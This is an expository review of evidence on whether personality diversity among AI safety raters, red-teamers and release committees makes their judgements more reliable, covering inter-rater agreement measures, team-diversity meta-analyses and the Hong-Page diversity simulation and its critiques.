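# Personality diversity among developers and evaluators, and the reliability of AI safety judgements

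## What personality diversity and reliability mean when people judge AI safety

AI companies and the outside organisations that examine their systems rely on people to judge whether those systems are safe. For example, a contractor reads a chatbot's answer about medicines and marks it harmful or harmless, or a committee reviews a new model's test results and decides whether to release it to the public. These people differ in knowledge and background. They also differ in temperament, such as how easily they worry and whether they enjoy arguments or avoid them. Personality diversity is how much the members of a group differ in temperament.

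Nobody appears to have directly tested whether a group with mixed personalities judges AI safety more reliably than a group of similar people. A direct test would measure reviewers' personalities, sort them into mixed and uniform groups, give every group the same material, and compare the verdicts with answers already known to be right. The existing evidence comes from related subjects and from a few studies that include part of this design.

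The closest study is Sang and Stanton (2021), *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*. They had 170 people fill in a ten-item personality questionnaire and rate two social media posts, one hateful and one neutral, on statements such as "This post encourages violence". They then split the raters at the median on each of five traits. For every trait, at least one part of the rating scale behaved differently in the two halves. More and less conscientious raters, for instance, differed on the questions about violence. This is fair evidence that personality affects safety-related ratings, though it is limited by the use of only two posts and a newly written scale. The study does not address the main question, because Sang and Stanton formed no groups and had no correct answers to compare the ratings with.

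### Who does the judging

In a rating task, a reviewer gives an item a score. Crowd raters, whom companies recruit through online platforms, do much of this work, and subject experts such as doctors do some of it. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case, in which 96 raters in India and the United States reviewed 990 conversations between people and a chatbot. For each conversation, 40 raters answered 24 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, choosing "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". Annotators for *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark that spans several languages and cultures, still choose among the same options and add a severity score on a five-point scale.

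In a search task, people look for problems rather than score a list of items. The main example is red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its failures before someone malicious does. A tester with a biology degree might try dozens of phrasings to see whether a model will supply a missing step in growing a dangerous pathogen. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) catalogues exercises whose testers include professional red-teamers, specialists in some field and crowdworkers. Some work alone and others in teams, and the number of participants ranges from under a hundred to over a thousand.

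In a decision task, a group chooses between options. For example, staff deciding on a release use the ratings and the red team's findings to choose between launching the model, launching it with restrictions and holding it back. Researchers who review proposals for safety work do a mix of tasks. They look for flaws that nobody has pointed out, then score the proposal, and may then meet to agree on what to fund.

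What a group could gain from a mix of personalities depends on the task. Ratings are usually averaged or put to a majority vote, so one unusual rater has little influence. In a search for faults, it is enough for one person to find the fault, even if everyone else misses it. A committee discusses the question before giving a single verdict, and its members may well persuade each other to abandon the right answer.

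### Measuring personality, and the spread of it

Psychologists mostly describe personality with the Big Five, a model of five broad traits. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers order and persistence, and extraversion covers sociability and assertiveness. Agreeableness covers compassion, respect and trust, and neuroticism covers a tendency towards anxiety, low mood and sudden changes in emotion. Each trait is a dimension, like height, so everyone falls somewhere on all five, and most people are somewhere in the middle.

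Researchers usually measure personality with a questionnaire. Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, built one with 60 short statements, twelve for each trait. EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2*, an entry in a University of California San Diego collection of survey measures, lists all 60. Respondents mark how far they agree that they are someone who "is talkative" or "worries a lot", from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Half the statements for each trait describe the opposite of the trait. "Tends to be quiet" counts against extraversion, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6 before averaging. This is meant to cancel out the habit of agreeing with everything. A person who answers 4 to all twelve extraversion statements gets six fours and, after the reversal, six twos, which average to 3, the midpoint.

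Self-descriptions of personality have limits. Soto and John compared 184 respondents' descriptions of themselves with descriptions by people who knew them. The two sets of scores correlated at .69 for extraversion but only .42 for openness (1 would be a perfect match). The weaker agreement on openness is a problem because one might most expect that trait to affect how people see an unfamiliar problem. Very short questionnaires, such as the ten-item one that Sang and Stanton used, have just two statements per trait and measure each trait even more roughly.

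A team's trait level is its members' average score on a trait, and its trait spread is how much their scores differ. Personality diversity means spread. For example, if five reviewers all score 3 for agreeableness and another five score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both teams have a level of 3, but the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 0 for the first team and about 1.4 for the second. A finding that teams with higher average carefulness do better work is about level, so it gives no reason to mix careful people with careless ones.

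In practice, the effects of a team's lowest score and its spread of scores are hard to separate. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, cite meta-analyses (studies that pool many earlier studies) in which the score of a team's least agreeable member predicted the team's performance, and variability in agreeableness hurt performance. But widening the spread around a fixed average nearly always lowers the minimum, as in the example above, where it falls from 3 to 1. A researcher who finds that the mixed team did worse cannot easily tell whether the mixture or the one very disagreeable person was the cause.

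Personality also gets confused with other differences. Two toxicologists with the same expertise may differ in how careful they are, and two equally agreeable people may hold opposing values on whether a chatbot should discuss drugs at all. Demographic differences, such as age, sex or nationality, are also distinct from personality, as is thinking style, the way a person approaches a problem. Published categories often combine these differences. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) sorts differences into demographic, job-related and cognitive ones, and counts both personality traits and level of education as cognitive. A benefit from "cognitive diversity" may therefore have nothing to do with personality. Other researchers use the term "deep-level diversity", which groups personality with values and culture.

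Attitudes are also easy to mistake for traits. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a task in which annotators checked AI-generated entries for tables of emissions data, which have right and wrong answers. Annotators with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate overall. They changed some correct entries, but they missed fewer errors. The result is relevant to safety review, where trusting a machine too readily is a hazard. However, it concerns an opinion about AI rather than a personality trait, and more than half of the annotators did not answer the attitude survey.

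### Agreement is not accuracy

In ordinary speech, a reliable reviewer gets things right, but in the study of measurement, inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different people give the same item the same rating. Suppose a chatbot recommends a painkiller to someone who has mentioned taking a blood thinner, and the combination can cause serious bleeding. Five reviewers who don't know about the interaction all mark the answer safe, so they agree perfectly on a wrong rating. If a pharmacist replaces one of them, agreement falls, but the group now includes someone who sees the danger. Whether that helps depends on how the ratings are used, because a majority vote would still be four to one for "safe".

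Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, found a related problem at an accounting-software company where bookkeepers check how an AI system has categorised transactions. From six months of logs, covering 541,621 checks by 483 people, they built a score that rewarded speed, steadiness and rarely reversing a decision. They counted a correction as surviving if no other reviewer overturned it. Among reviewers who seldom revised their own work, the score averaged 76.2 for a group whose corrections survived 5.2% of the time and 70.1 for a group whose corrections survived 99.2% of the time. The survival gap is so large partly because Sinha and Pandey used survival to divide the groups, and their measure of being right is itself a kind of agreement. Even so, a manager who mistook steadiness for expertise would have favoured the reviewers whose corrections rarely survived.

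Some ratings have no correct answer. In *Personality Matters* (2025), users of one personality type rated the chatbot Claude 3.5 as more helpful than GPT-4, by 4.4 to 3.6 out of 5, while users of another type preferred GPT-4 by 4.3 to 3.7, and neither group was wrong. Safety ratings range from similar questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, to matters of fact, such as whether a dose is lethal. We can tell whether a mixed group was more accurate only on questions towards the factual end.

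Small panels can also hide how much people disagree. For about a quarter of the conversations that Aroyo and colleagues studied, the 40 raters split almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe". Three raters drawn at random from an evenly split pool will all give the same answer nearly one time in four. Individual raters were also inconsistent. Of the nineteen who came back four months later, eleven contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one of them did so 3,199 times.

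The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is one of two common measures of agreement, and it suits numerical scores. When several reviewers score the severity of fifty chatbot answers, the scores vary partly because some answers are worse than others, and partly because some reviewers are stricter or lose concentration. The ICC is the share of the total variation that comes from the answers. If differences between answers contribute a variance of 6 and everything else contributes 2, the ICC is 6 divided by 8, or 0.75. Under one widespread convention, values below 0.5 are poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. Under an older convention, 0.75 is already "excellent", so the number is more informative than the adjective in a paper's abstract.

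Some versions of the ICC ignore differences in strictness. *AVI-Personality* (2026), a collection of video interviews in which trained observers rated the speakers' personalities, uses one that reflects only whether raters rank people in a similar order. A reviewer who always scores one point higher than a colleague does not lower that version of the ICC, but the difference would matter a good deal if a score of 4 triggered a block. The ICC also depends on whether it describes one reviewer or the average of several. Five reviewers whose individual ICC is 0.4 have an ICC of about 0.77 for their average, even though their individual judgements are no more reliable.

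Krippendorff's alpha works for categories as well as scores, and for any number of raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Full agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number. Correcting for chance matters in safety work because dangerous answers are often rare, so reviewers can agree on most answers just by marking most of them safe. If two reviewers each mark 10 answers out of 100 as unsafe, but only one answer is on both lists, they agree on 82 of the 100, yet alpha is almost exactly 0. If seven answers are on both lists, they agree on 94, and alpha is about 0.67. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised relying on data at 0.80 or above and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. Agreement on contested material is often far lower.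 Sang and Stanton cite an earlier hate-speech study whose annotators reached only 0.29, even though some of them had seen Twitter's definition of hateful conduct.

Neither the ICC nor alpha measures whether judgements are correct. If five reviewers all trust answers that sound professional, their shared error raises the ICC, because in the ratings it looks the same as a real difference between the answers. Sang and Stanton suspect that agreement on hate speech will be strong only where the annotators are very alike. If they are right, mixing personalities could lower alpha while making the group's verdicts more accurate.

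### Why a mixed group might do better, or worse

Wallrich and colleagues trace research on team diversity to two theories that point in opposite directions. One holds that people who differ bring a wider range of knowledge and ideas, so as a group they have fewer blind spots. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, apply this theory to AI. They argue that a varied group labelling conversations with a healthcare chatbot will draw on more kinds of background knowledge, and that its members will be less likely to err in the same direction on the same items. They add that people in socially uniform groups tend to leave out what they know because they assume everyone else already knows it. They expect diversity to help with complex or uncertain tasks, but to bring little benefit in routine ones.

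The opposing view comes from social identity theory, which holds that people favour those they see as similar to themselves. It predicts that members of a mixed group will trust each other less, communicate worse and quarrel more. The review *What Differences Make a Difference?* concluded that most of the evidence supported this view. *Work group diversity and group performance* (2004) combined the two views in a model in which bias between subgroups disrupts the exchange of information that makes diversity useful.

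Neither argument fits personality well. The optimistic one is mostly about knowledge, and an anxious pharmacist knows the same drug interactions as a calm one. Her anxiety might change how long she keeps looking, or how readily she calls a borderline answer unsafe, but a group gains from that only if her colleagues tend to err the other way. The pessimistic argument is strongest for differences that people can see at once, such as age or ethnicity, whereas it can take weeks to discover that a colleague is disorganised. Temperament can still cause friction in a release meeting, where nobody may want to listen to an abrasive member who is right about a danger. Crowd raters who work alone never meet, so they avoid this friction, and mixing personalities helps them only if different personalities make different mistakes.

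## Workplace teams: six decades of studies

Researchers were comparing mixed and uniform workplace teams long before anyone reviewed chatbots. They measure how much the members of a board, factory crew or engineering group differ, then check whether the more varied teams do better. Most of these teams made products or ran companies, so their work only partly resembles safety review. But they had to cooperate and settle disagreements, as a committee deciding whether to release an AI model would.

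The largest review of this research is the meta-analysis by Wallrich and colleagues, which covers studies from 1961 to 2023. It was a registered report, so a journal accepted the plan before data collection began. This made it harder for the reviewers to pick the analysis with the most striking result after seeing the data. They searched in 13 languages, found roughly 50,000 sources and kept 615. Each study had to report the performance of whole teams, typically of 3 to 25 people, and measure how much the members differed rather than how different they felt. Student teams counted only if they did something like running a real company. The reviewers extracted 2,638 correlations between a team's diversity on some characteristic and its performance, including many that the original researchers had reported only as background.

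### A very small average

Wallrich and colleagues decided in advance that r = .1 was the smallest correlation worth caring about. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance associated with diversity, so .1 corresponds to 1%. They needed a threshold because even a trivial correlation can be statistically significant in such a large dataset.

The average across all kinds of diversity was .024. Job-related diversity, such as differences in function or length of service, had the highest average at .042, followed by cognitive diversity at .020 and demographic diversity at .014. All of these averages were reliably above zero and below .1.

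A correlation of .02 is very small in practice. If a company split its teams into a more diverse half and a less diverse half, about 50.6% of the more diverse teams would outperform the company's median team, compared with 50% if diversity made no difference. At a correlation of .1, the figure would be about 53%. Both estimates assume that diversity and performance follow a bell curve.

Correlations vary widely around the average, though. For cognitive diversity, the 80% credibility interval, which estimates where the middle 80% of true correlations lie across studies after allowing for chance error, runs from −.17 to .21. The confidence interval, which shows how precisely we know the average, runs only from .001 to .039. So cognitive diversity probably helps noticeably in some settings and does harm in others. Even research on similar organisations can conflict. One study of US federal agencies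 linked ethnic diversity to better performance, and another linked it to worse.

The result for personality was inconclusive, because the data could rule out neither a correlation of zero nor one of .1 or larger. The figure for cognitive diversity is not a substitute, because about 60% of the correlations in that category concerned people's level of education or the subject of their degrees.

The sample is also unusual because about 43% of the data concerned top management teams, which researchers often judged by their company's financial results. Profits depend on much more than who runs the company, which may explain why the average correlation was lower for financial performance (.011) than for other outcomes (.033). The overall average is therefore a poor guide to a small panel of reviewers that produces only verdicts.

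### When diversity helps more

Wallrich and colleagues expected diversity to help most with complex tasks, where a team needs all the knowledge it can get. They classed a task as highly complex if it required postgraduate education or extensive professional expertise, a category that included professional sports and would include much expert safety review. Cognitive and job-related diversity did correlate more positively with performance on complex tasks, but the average correlations were still below .1. When the reviewers accounted for other circumstances, the effect of complexity was only marginal for cognitive diversity and disappeared for job-related diversity.

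Creative work followed a similar pattern, with an average correlation of .056 for creativity and innovation, compared with .020 for other outcomes. Research and development teams averaged .058, against .020 for other teams, but this advantage came from job-related diversity, not cognitive diversity. A red team is somewhat like a research team because its members have to think of attacks that nobody has tried. On this evidence, the best reason to vary its membership is to bring in people from different jobs.

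Culture also made a small difference. Cognitive diversity had a less favourable link with performance in more collectivist countries, where people give more weight to the group than to the individual. Diversity in general had a less favourable link in countries where people more readily accept unequal power. Wallrich and colleagues take this to mean that teams must share authority for members with unusual views to contribute. That is plausible, and it would matter when a junior tester objects to a launch that a senior executive wants. But they measured culture by country rather than by team, so the finding is weak evidence about any one committee.

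Together, these circumstances explain little of the variation between results. The reviewers had said in advance that a circumstance would matter if it explained at least 5% of that variation, and none of those they had planned to test came close. Task complexity explained almost none of it and collectivism 0.2%. Country and team function, which the reviewers added later, explained an estimated 3.9% and 3.0%, but might explain more.

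Wallrich and colleagues had little data for two of the comparisons most relevant to safety review. They expected diversity to help more with producing many ideas than with agreeing on the best one, which is roughly the difference between searching for faults and deciding on a release. They found no significant difference, but they could classify only about a tenth of their correlations this way. They also wanted to test psychological safety, meaning whether members feel able to speak up without being punished for it. Few studies reported it, and all that did described teams where it was high. This is a serious gap, because a team cannot use a timid reviewer's doubts if it never hears them.

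### Personality: the average and the mix

Studies of personality in teams are fewer and smaller. In *Personality and Team Performance*, Peeters, van Tuijl and colleagues (2006) pooled those that used the Big Five and analysed each trait's average and spread within a team separately. The correlations with performance below are corrected for measurement error. Emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism.

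| Trait | Higher average in the team | Wider spread in the team |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .20 | −.24 |
| Agreeableness | .24 | −.12 |
| Extraversion | .04 | .06 |
| Emotional stability | .04 | .02 |
| Openness | .03 | −.01 |

Teams did better when their members were careful and cooperative, and when they were similar to each other in both traits. The correlation between spread in conscientiousness and performance was −.24, which is large for this field. It implies that only about 42% of the more mixed half of teams would outperform the median team. This may be because meticulous people resent having to redo a careless colleague's work, and the colleague may let them carry on doing it. Neither the average nor the spread of the other three traits had a clear link with performance.

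However, the results for spread rest on only six samples with 332 teams, and those for openness on four samples with 222. Some teams worked in manufacturing or customer service or laid underground cables, and others were students doing course projects or building bridges out of newspaper. A wide range of openness might help people imagine how a model could fail, but these tasks are unlikely to have shown this.

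A team's average on a trait and its spread are also difficult to separate. In the studies that Peeters and colleagues pooled, teams with a wider spread of agreeableness tended to have a lower average (a correlation of −.36), as did teams with a wider spread of conscientiousness, though less strongly (−.22). In a rough calculation from their uncorrected figures that holds the average constant, the correlation between spread and performance shrinks from −.09 to about −.03 for agreeableness, but only from −.17 to about −.14 for conscientiousness. The calculation is weak evidence because it combines figures from partly different samples, but it suggests that the apparent harm from mixed agreeableness came mostly from having disagreeable people in the team.

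*Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance* (Bell, 2007) is another meta-analysis of team composition. Triana, Kim and colleagues (2020) report in *The Relationship Between Team Deep-Level Diversity and Team Performance* that Bell's correlations between the spread of personality traits and performance all fell between −.03 and .03. That is hard to reconcile with a substantial penalty for mixed conscientiousness. Because the earlier result rests on few samples, it seems safer to treat the penalty as possible than as established.

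Bell also found that the relationship between personality and team performance depends on the study setting and on how researchers summarise a trait across the team. The relationship was negligible in laboratory studies. In field studies, a team's average conscientiousness and openness strongly predicted its performance, as did the score of its least agreeable member. Peeters and colleagues found a similar difference between students and professionals. In professional teams, most of which had worked together for a year or more, performance had a correlation of .51 with average agreeableness and .42 with average conscientiousness. In student teams, both correlations were practically zero. A short experiment with strangers could therefore miss effects of personality that would appear in a permanent review team.

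The choice of summary reflects an assumption about how a team works. *The Team Personality–Team Performance Relationship Revisited* (2009) describes a theory in which the average is the best summary when members rarely exchange work. That fits crowd raters, whose ratings a company averages. In a committee, one hostile member can spoil a meeting, so the lowest member's score may be more informative.

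More recent work has not changed the earlier conclusions much. Qu (2024), in *Deep-level team composition predicting team processes and effectiveness*, a dissertation at the University of Minnesota, found that cognitive ability was the most robust predictor of team task performance, whether she used the team's average, highest or lowest score. The Big Five traits had significant but fairly small positive relationships with performance. She concluded that organisations would do better to develop the teams they have, since choosing members for performance is often impractical. Cangialosi and Odoardi (2025), in *Team Personality Composition*, studied combinations of traits in 82 teams at three Italian organisations and found that openness was a necessary condition for innovation. That could be a reason to want open-minded people on a red team, but the finding concerns how open team members are,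 not how much they differ in openness.

### Conflict as a cost

Diverse teams may work together less well even when their performance doesn't suffer. Triana and colleagues examined this by pooling 280 correlations from 94 papers on deep-level diversity. They found almost no link with performance (−.01), the same estimate that van Dijk and colleagues had found in a 2012 meta-analysis. But diverse teams reported more conflict (.14), had poorer team processes, including communication, coordination and information sharing (−.13), and were slightly less cohesive and trusting (−.09).

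Personality differences accounted for little of the trouble in these figures. Triana and colleagues also analysed differences in personality, values and culture separately. Personality differences had correlations of only .06 with conflict and .03 with team processes, neither clearly different from zero. Cohesion and trust were slightly lower in teams with more varied personalities (−.07). Differences in values had a much stronger link with poor team processes (−.33), and cultural differences had the strongest link with conflict (.29). The contrast is firm for team processes but less so for conflict, where the statistical test did not confirm that the kind of difference mattered. On this evidence, a panel with both calm and anxious reviewers should have less friction than one whose members disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss drugs at all.

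The figures also need to be treated with care because some of the studies measured diversity by asking people how different they thought their team members were from one another. Colleagues who have argued for months may well come to see each other as different, in which case the conflict caused the diversity they reported.

The harm from diversity also varied with the kind of team. Triana and colleagues predicted that executives would handle their differences better than other people, but found the reverse. The correlation between deep-level diversity and team processes was −.37 in executive teams, compared with −.03 in other teams. It was also more negative for complex tasks (−.18) than for simple ones (−.01), although diverse teams did not report more conflict on complex tasks. This is the least encouraging result for release committees, which are often groups of senior people making complex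 decisions. But deep-level diversity here includes values and culture as well as personality. Values accounted for most of the negative effect on team processes overall, so they may also explain the executives' difficulties.

In the same meta-analysis, conflict correlated at −.20 with performance. Multiplying this by the .14 for deep-level diversity gives an indirect effect on performance of about −.03, or about −.01 using the figure for personality alone.

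Some researchers have hoped that the right kind of conflict would be good for teams. They distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the work itself, from relationship conflict, which is personal. Process conflict is about who should do what and how, and status conflict is about who ranks above whom. The latest meta-analysis, *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025), describes how the evidence on task conflict has shifted back and forth. A 2003 review put its correlation with performance at −.23, and a much larger one in 2012 put it at −.01. Yuan and colleagues found that all four kinds were associated with worse performance on average, though the results for task and relationship conflict varied widely between situations.

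The correlation between conflict and poor team performance does not show that safety reviewers should argue less. A tester who tells a committee that a model is not ready to launch is causing task conflict, and if she is right, the committee needs it. Teams whose projects are failing also have more to argue about, so poor performance may cause some of the conflict.

A popular explanation for the near-zero averages is that diversity's benefits and harms cancel out. In *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor used 218 studies to test whether diversity leads teams both to discuss relevant information more thoroughly and to split into subgroups. They found neither effect for differences in gender, age, education, function or experience. The only effect they found for ethnic diversity was that teams discussed information slightly less thoroughly. They did not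 test personality diversity, whose benefits and harms could still offset each other. But its measured harms are small, so there isn't much for a hidden benefit to cancel.

### From performance ratings to safety verdicts

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Success may lead to diversity, if successful companies can recruit from a wider range of people, or a good manager may both hire unusual people and run an effective team. Wallrich and colleagues found few experiments, mostly in artificial laboratory settings, but the experimental results did not differ significantly from those of the other studies. They argue that the lack of a substantial correlation is still informative, because a strong causal effect ought to produce one. That seems right for the average team, but it doesn't rule out a strong effect in an unusual kind of team that nobody has studied.

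Van Dijk and colleagues found significant correlations between diversity and performance when people rated performance subjectively, but not when it was measured objectively, for example by output or profit. This dependence on subjective ratings seems not to be a serious problem for cognitive diversity, since Wallrich and colleagues got the same estimate when they restricted their analysis to the 1,547 correlations with objective measures.

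This is a bigger problem for the personality results, because the performance scores that Peeters and colleagues used came almost entirely from supervisors and instructors. Such ratings often cover planning, punctuality and communication within the team as well as the quality of the work. A team that bickers can therefore get a lower score even if its work is excellent, which would make teams that mix careful and careless people look worse than they were.

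Such a rating could reward the wrong safety review panel. If five similar people got along, approved every model on schedule and wrote clear reports, their manager would rate them highly, perhaps until one of the models caused harm. A more quarrelsome panel that finished late but spotted the danger would get a lower rating. Triana and colleagues list accuracy among the performance measures in their studies, but they pool it with productivity and quantity, so their average does not isolate diversity's effect on accuracy.

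Besides conflict, reviewers who meet also risk losing information that individual members had, even in a friendly discussion. The important question for crowd raters who work alone is whether their mistakes differ, which team performance scores don't measure.

### Is a moderate amount of diversity best?

All the averages so far assume that each additional bit of diversity has the same effect, which is unlikely. A popular alternative is an inverted U, where performance rises as a uniform team becomes more varied, peaks, and then falls once the members have too little in common. If so, a straight line fitted to the data could easily come out flat. The tiny average correlations are therefore compatible with a sizeable benefit from moderate diversity.

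The direct evidence for a peak is poor. Of the 534 English-language reports that Wallrich and colleagues included, only 33 tested for a curve. Among the 26 that predicted one, 88% found at least partial support. That figure overstates the support for a peak, because the predictions contradicted each other. Most were for an inverted U, but about a quarter were for the opposite, with moderately diverse teams doing worst because they split into a few rival camps. The reviewers also saw signs that researchers had reported their tests selectively.

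Most of the tests could not have shown a peak. Researchers usually add the square of diversity to their equation and report an inverted U if its coefficient is negative and significant. But a negative coefficient shows only that the curve bends downwards. Suppose performance goes from 10 to 14 to 16 to 17 as diversity increases in equal steps. The coefficient is negative because the gains shrink, yet the most diverse team performs best. To demonstrate a peak, a researcher has to show that performance rises significantly before the supposed turning point and falls significantly after it. Wallrich and colleagues found only one article, by Hoisl and colleagues (2016), that tested the turning point correctly.

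It is also unclear what counts as a "moderate" mix of personalities. Six reviewers who score 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 on agreeableness have a standard deviation of 2, while six who score 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation of about 1.3. By this usual measure, the first group is more diverse, although it contains only two kinds of people. If teams like the first did badly, a researcher would record a decline at high diversity. But the cause might be a split between two camps, in which case adding people with scores in between could help.

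## The simulation in which random problem solvers beat the best ones

The claim that diversity beats ability comes mostly from a computer simulation, and real teams gain little on average from being diverse. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, compared teams of simple search programs. Teams of randomly chosen programs did better than teams of the programs that scored highest on their own. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that this famous result has been cited in support of causes as different as tuberculosis programmes and diversity in the armed forces.

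### How the model works

The problem is a ring of 2,000 positions. Each position represents a possible solution, such as a design for an engine, and has a random value between 0 and 100 that measures how good the solution is. Because the values are random, a position's value can't be predicted from those of its neighbours.

Each problem solver, or agent, is a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12. An agent with the list (1, 4, 11) looks 1 position ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same with 4, then 11, then 1 again, each time from its current position, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. The order of the steps matters, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents. Each agent starts once from every position on the ring, and its ability is the average value of the positions where it stops.

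The members of a team take turns. The first agent searches until it can't find a better solution, the second continues from there, and the turns repeat until no member can improve on the result.

A smaller ring shows how this can help. Suppose there are ten positions and each agent has only two step sizes.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
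| Value | 30 | 50 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 70 | 95 | 15 |

Agent A has steps of 1 and 3. Starting from position 1, it moves to position 2, finds lower values at positions 5 and 3, and stops with a value of 50. Agent B has steps of 2 and 5. From the same start, it rejects position 3, moves to 6 and then to 8, and stops with a value of 70. If B takes over where A stopped, it moves from position 2 to 4 and then to 9, which has the highest value on the ring, 95. A and B together therefore do better than a team of two Bs, which would reach only 70, even though B is the better searcher from this start.

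In one run of the full simulation, the best of the 1,320 agents scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 on their own, and ten random agents averaged 85.6. As teams, the ten best reached 93.2 and the ten random agents 94.7. Hong and Page also reported averages over 50 runs:

| Team | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
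| 10 agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The best agents do worse as a team because they are too alike. On any one ring, a few step sizes happen to work well, and the top agents share them. On one of the rings Grim and colleagues generated, all nine top agents used the steps 4 and 12, so they would tend to get stuck in the same places. A team of 20 top agents is more varied than a team of ten, so the random team's lead is smaller at that size.

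The simulation is sound. When Grim and colleagues repeated it with teams of nine on 1,000 rings, the random team won 97.6% of the time, with an average of 94.82 against 92.53 for the team of best agents. But the lead is only about two points, and the worst agent is only three points behind the best, so choosing at random lowers a team's average ability very little. Safety reviewers could differ much more in ability, since a pool could include both a toxicologist and someone who has never heard of drug interactions.

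### The theorem and its assumptions

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that was meant to explain the simulation. It covers problems with a finite number of possible solutions, one of which is the best. All agents value the solutions in the same way, and a team stops only at a solution that none of its members would leave. There are four further assumptions:

- **Competence:** An agent never ends up with a worse solution than it started with, and running it again from its stopping point changes nothing.
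- **Difficulty:** Every agent fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- **Diversity:** For every solution except the best, at least one agent in the pool would move away from it.
- **Uniqueness:** One agent has a higher average score than all the others.

The theorem compares two teams of equal size. The first is drawn at random from the pool, and the same agent can be drawn more than once. The second consists of the top scorers from a much larger group drawn in the same way. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are sizes for the teams and the larger group at which the random team does better.

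*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson, 2014) explains the proof with a die. In the example, the pool contains six agents, one for each face, and agent 1 is the best. Fifty throws pick the random team. It almost certainly includes all six agents (the chance of a missing face is below 0.1%), so by the diversity assumption it always finds the best solution. Another 10,000 throws produce the larger group, in which agent 1 appears about 1,667 times, so the top fifty are all copies of agent 1. By the competence assumption, fifty copies achieve no more than one, and by the difficulty assumption, agent 1 sometimes fails to find the best solution.

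The result depends mainly on the diversity assumption, which guarantees that a team containing everyone can't get stuck. Because the best agent is unique and the supply of copies is unlimited, the opposing team consists only of copies of that agent. So the theorem in effect compares the whole pool with its best member.

### Objections and replies

Thompson, a mathematician, argued that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because two solutions might have the same value. Agents could then move back and forth between them, which satisfies the diversity assumption, without ever getting closer to the best solution. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value fixes this. Page replied in 2015 that a condition in his book *The Difference* already dealt with the problem. Romaniega checked the book for *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page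 Theorem* (2023) and found the same gap in its wording. This dispute matters little because the error is easy to fix.

The charge of triviality is more serious. Thompson pointed out that it is no surprise when a group containing the best agent and several others outperforms the best agent alone. An employer also cannot hire fifty copies of one applicant. Hong and Page had acknowledged in the original paper that the top agents were identical only because the version they presented was simple, and that in a more general version they are similar but need not be the same. That partly answers the complaint about copies. But the theorem still applies only when groups are large enough, so it is of little help to someone choosing a panel of ten.

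Thompson also showed that the simulation doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. If a team reaches the second-highest position on the ring and no agent can look more than 20 positions ahead, the whole team is stuck unless the highest position is among those 20. The chance of that is about 1 in 100. So the theorem can't explain the simulation's result. Grim and colleagues accept that the simulation breaks the diversity assumption, and they treat the simulation, rather than the theorem, as the main evidence.

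Her most interesting objection was that the random teams won because they were random, not because they were diverse. She built teams with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's own measure, and every one scored below the median of 200 random teams. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejected most of her criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but thought her discussion of randomness valuable.

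A better explanation, from Grim and colleagues, is that Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares two agents' lists place by place, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different even though they contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues instead built teams to cover as many different step sizes as possible, those teams clearly beat the random ones. A team benefits from the range of methods its members have between them, which a poor measure of diversity can miss. A personality questionnaire might miss it too, if two reviewers with very different scores work in the same way.

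Romaniega mainly criticises the use of the theorem in politics. The political theorist Hélène Landemore used it to argue that inclusive democracy makes better decisions than rule by experts. She wrote that a random group of people who think differently would do better than "a bunch of Einsteins". Romaniega objects that the theorem assumes that a bunch of Einsteins can do no more than one Einstein, and that a large enough random group will include him. These assumptions also imply that such a group always reaches the right answer unanimously, though Landemore accepts that real deliberation rarely ends in unanimity.

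Romaniega then proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity. Members can block each other's proposals, so a team may end in deadlock. The diverse team's slightly lower ability is enough to make it lose to the less diverse team. He doesn't think this theorem describes society either, but it shows how easily a reasonable change in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion.

### When skill carries over between problems

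Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, also criticised the political use of the simulation, partly because its best agents aren't experts in the usual sense. We expect someone who is good at judging the fuel efficiency of this year's cars to be good at judging next year's. But an agent's score on one of Hong and Page's random rings doesn't predict its score on another, so the top agents are just lucky.

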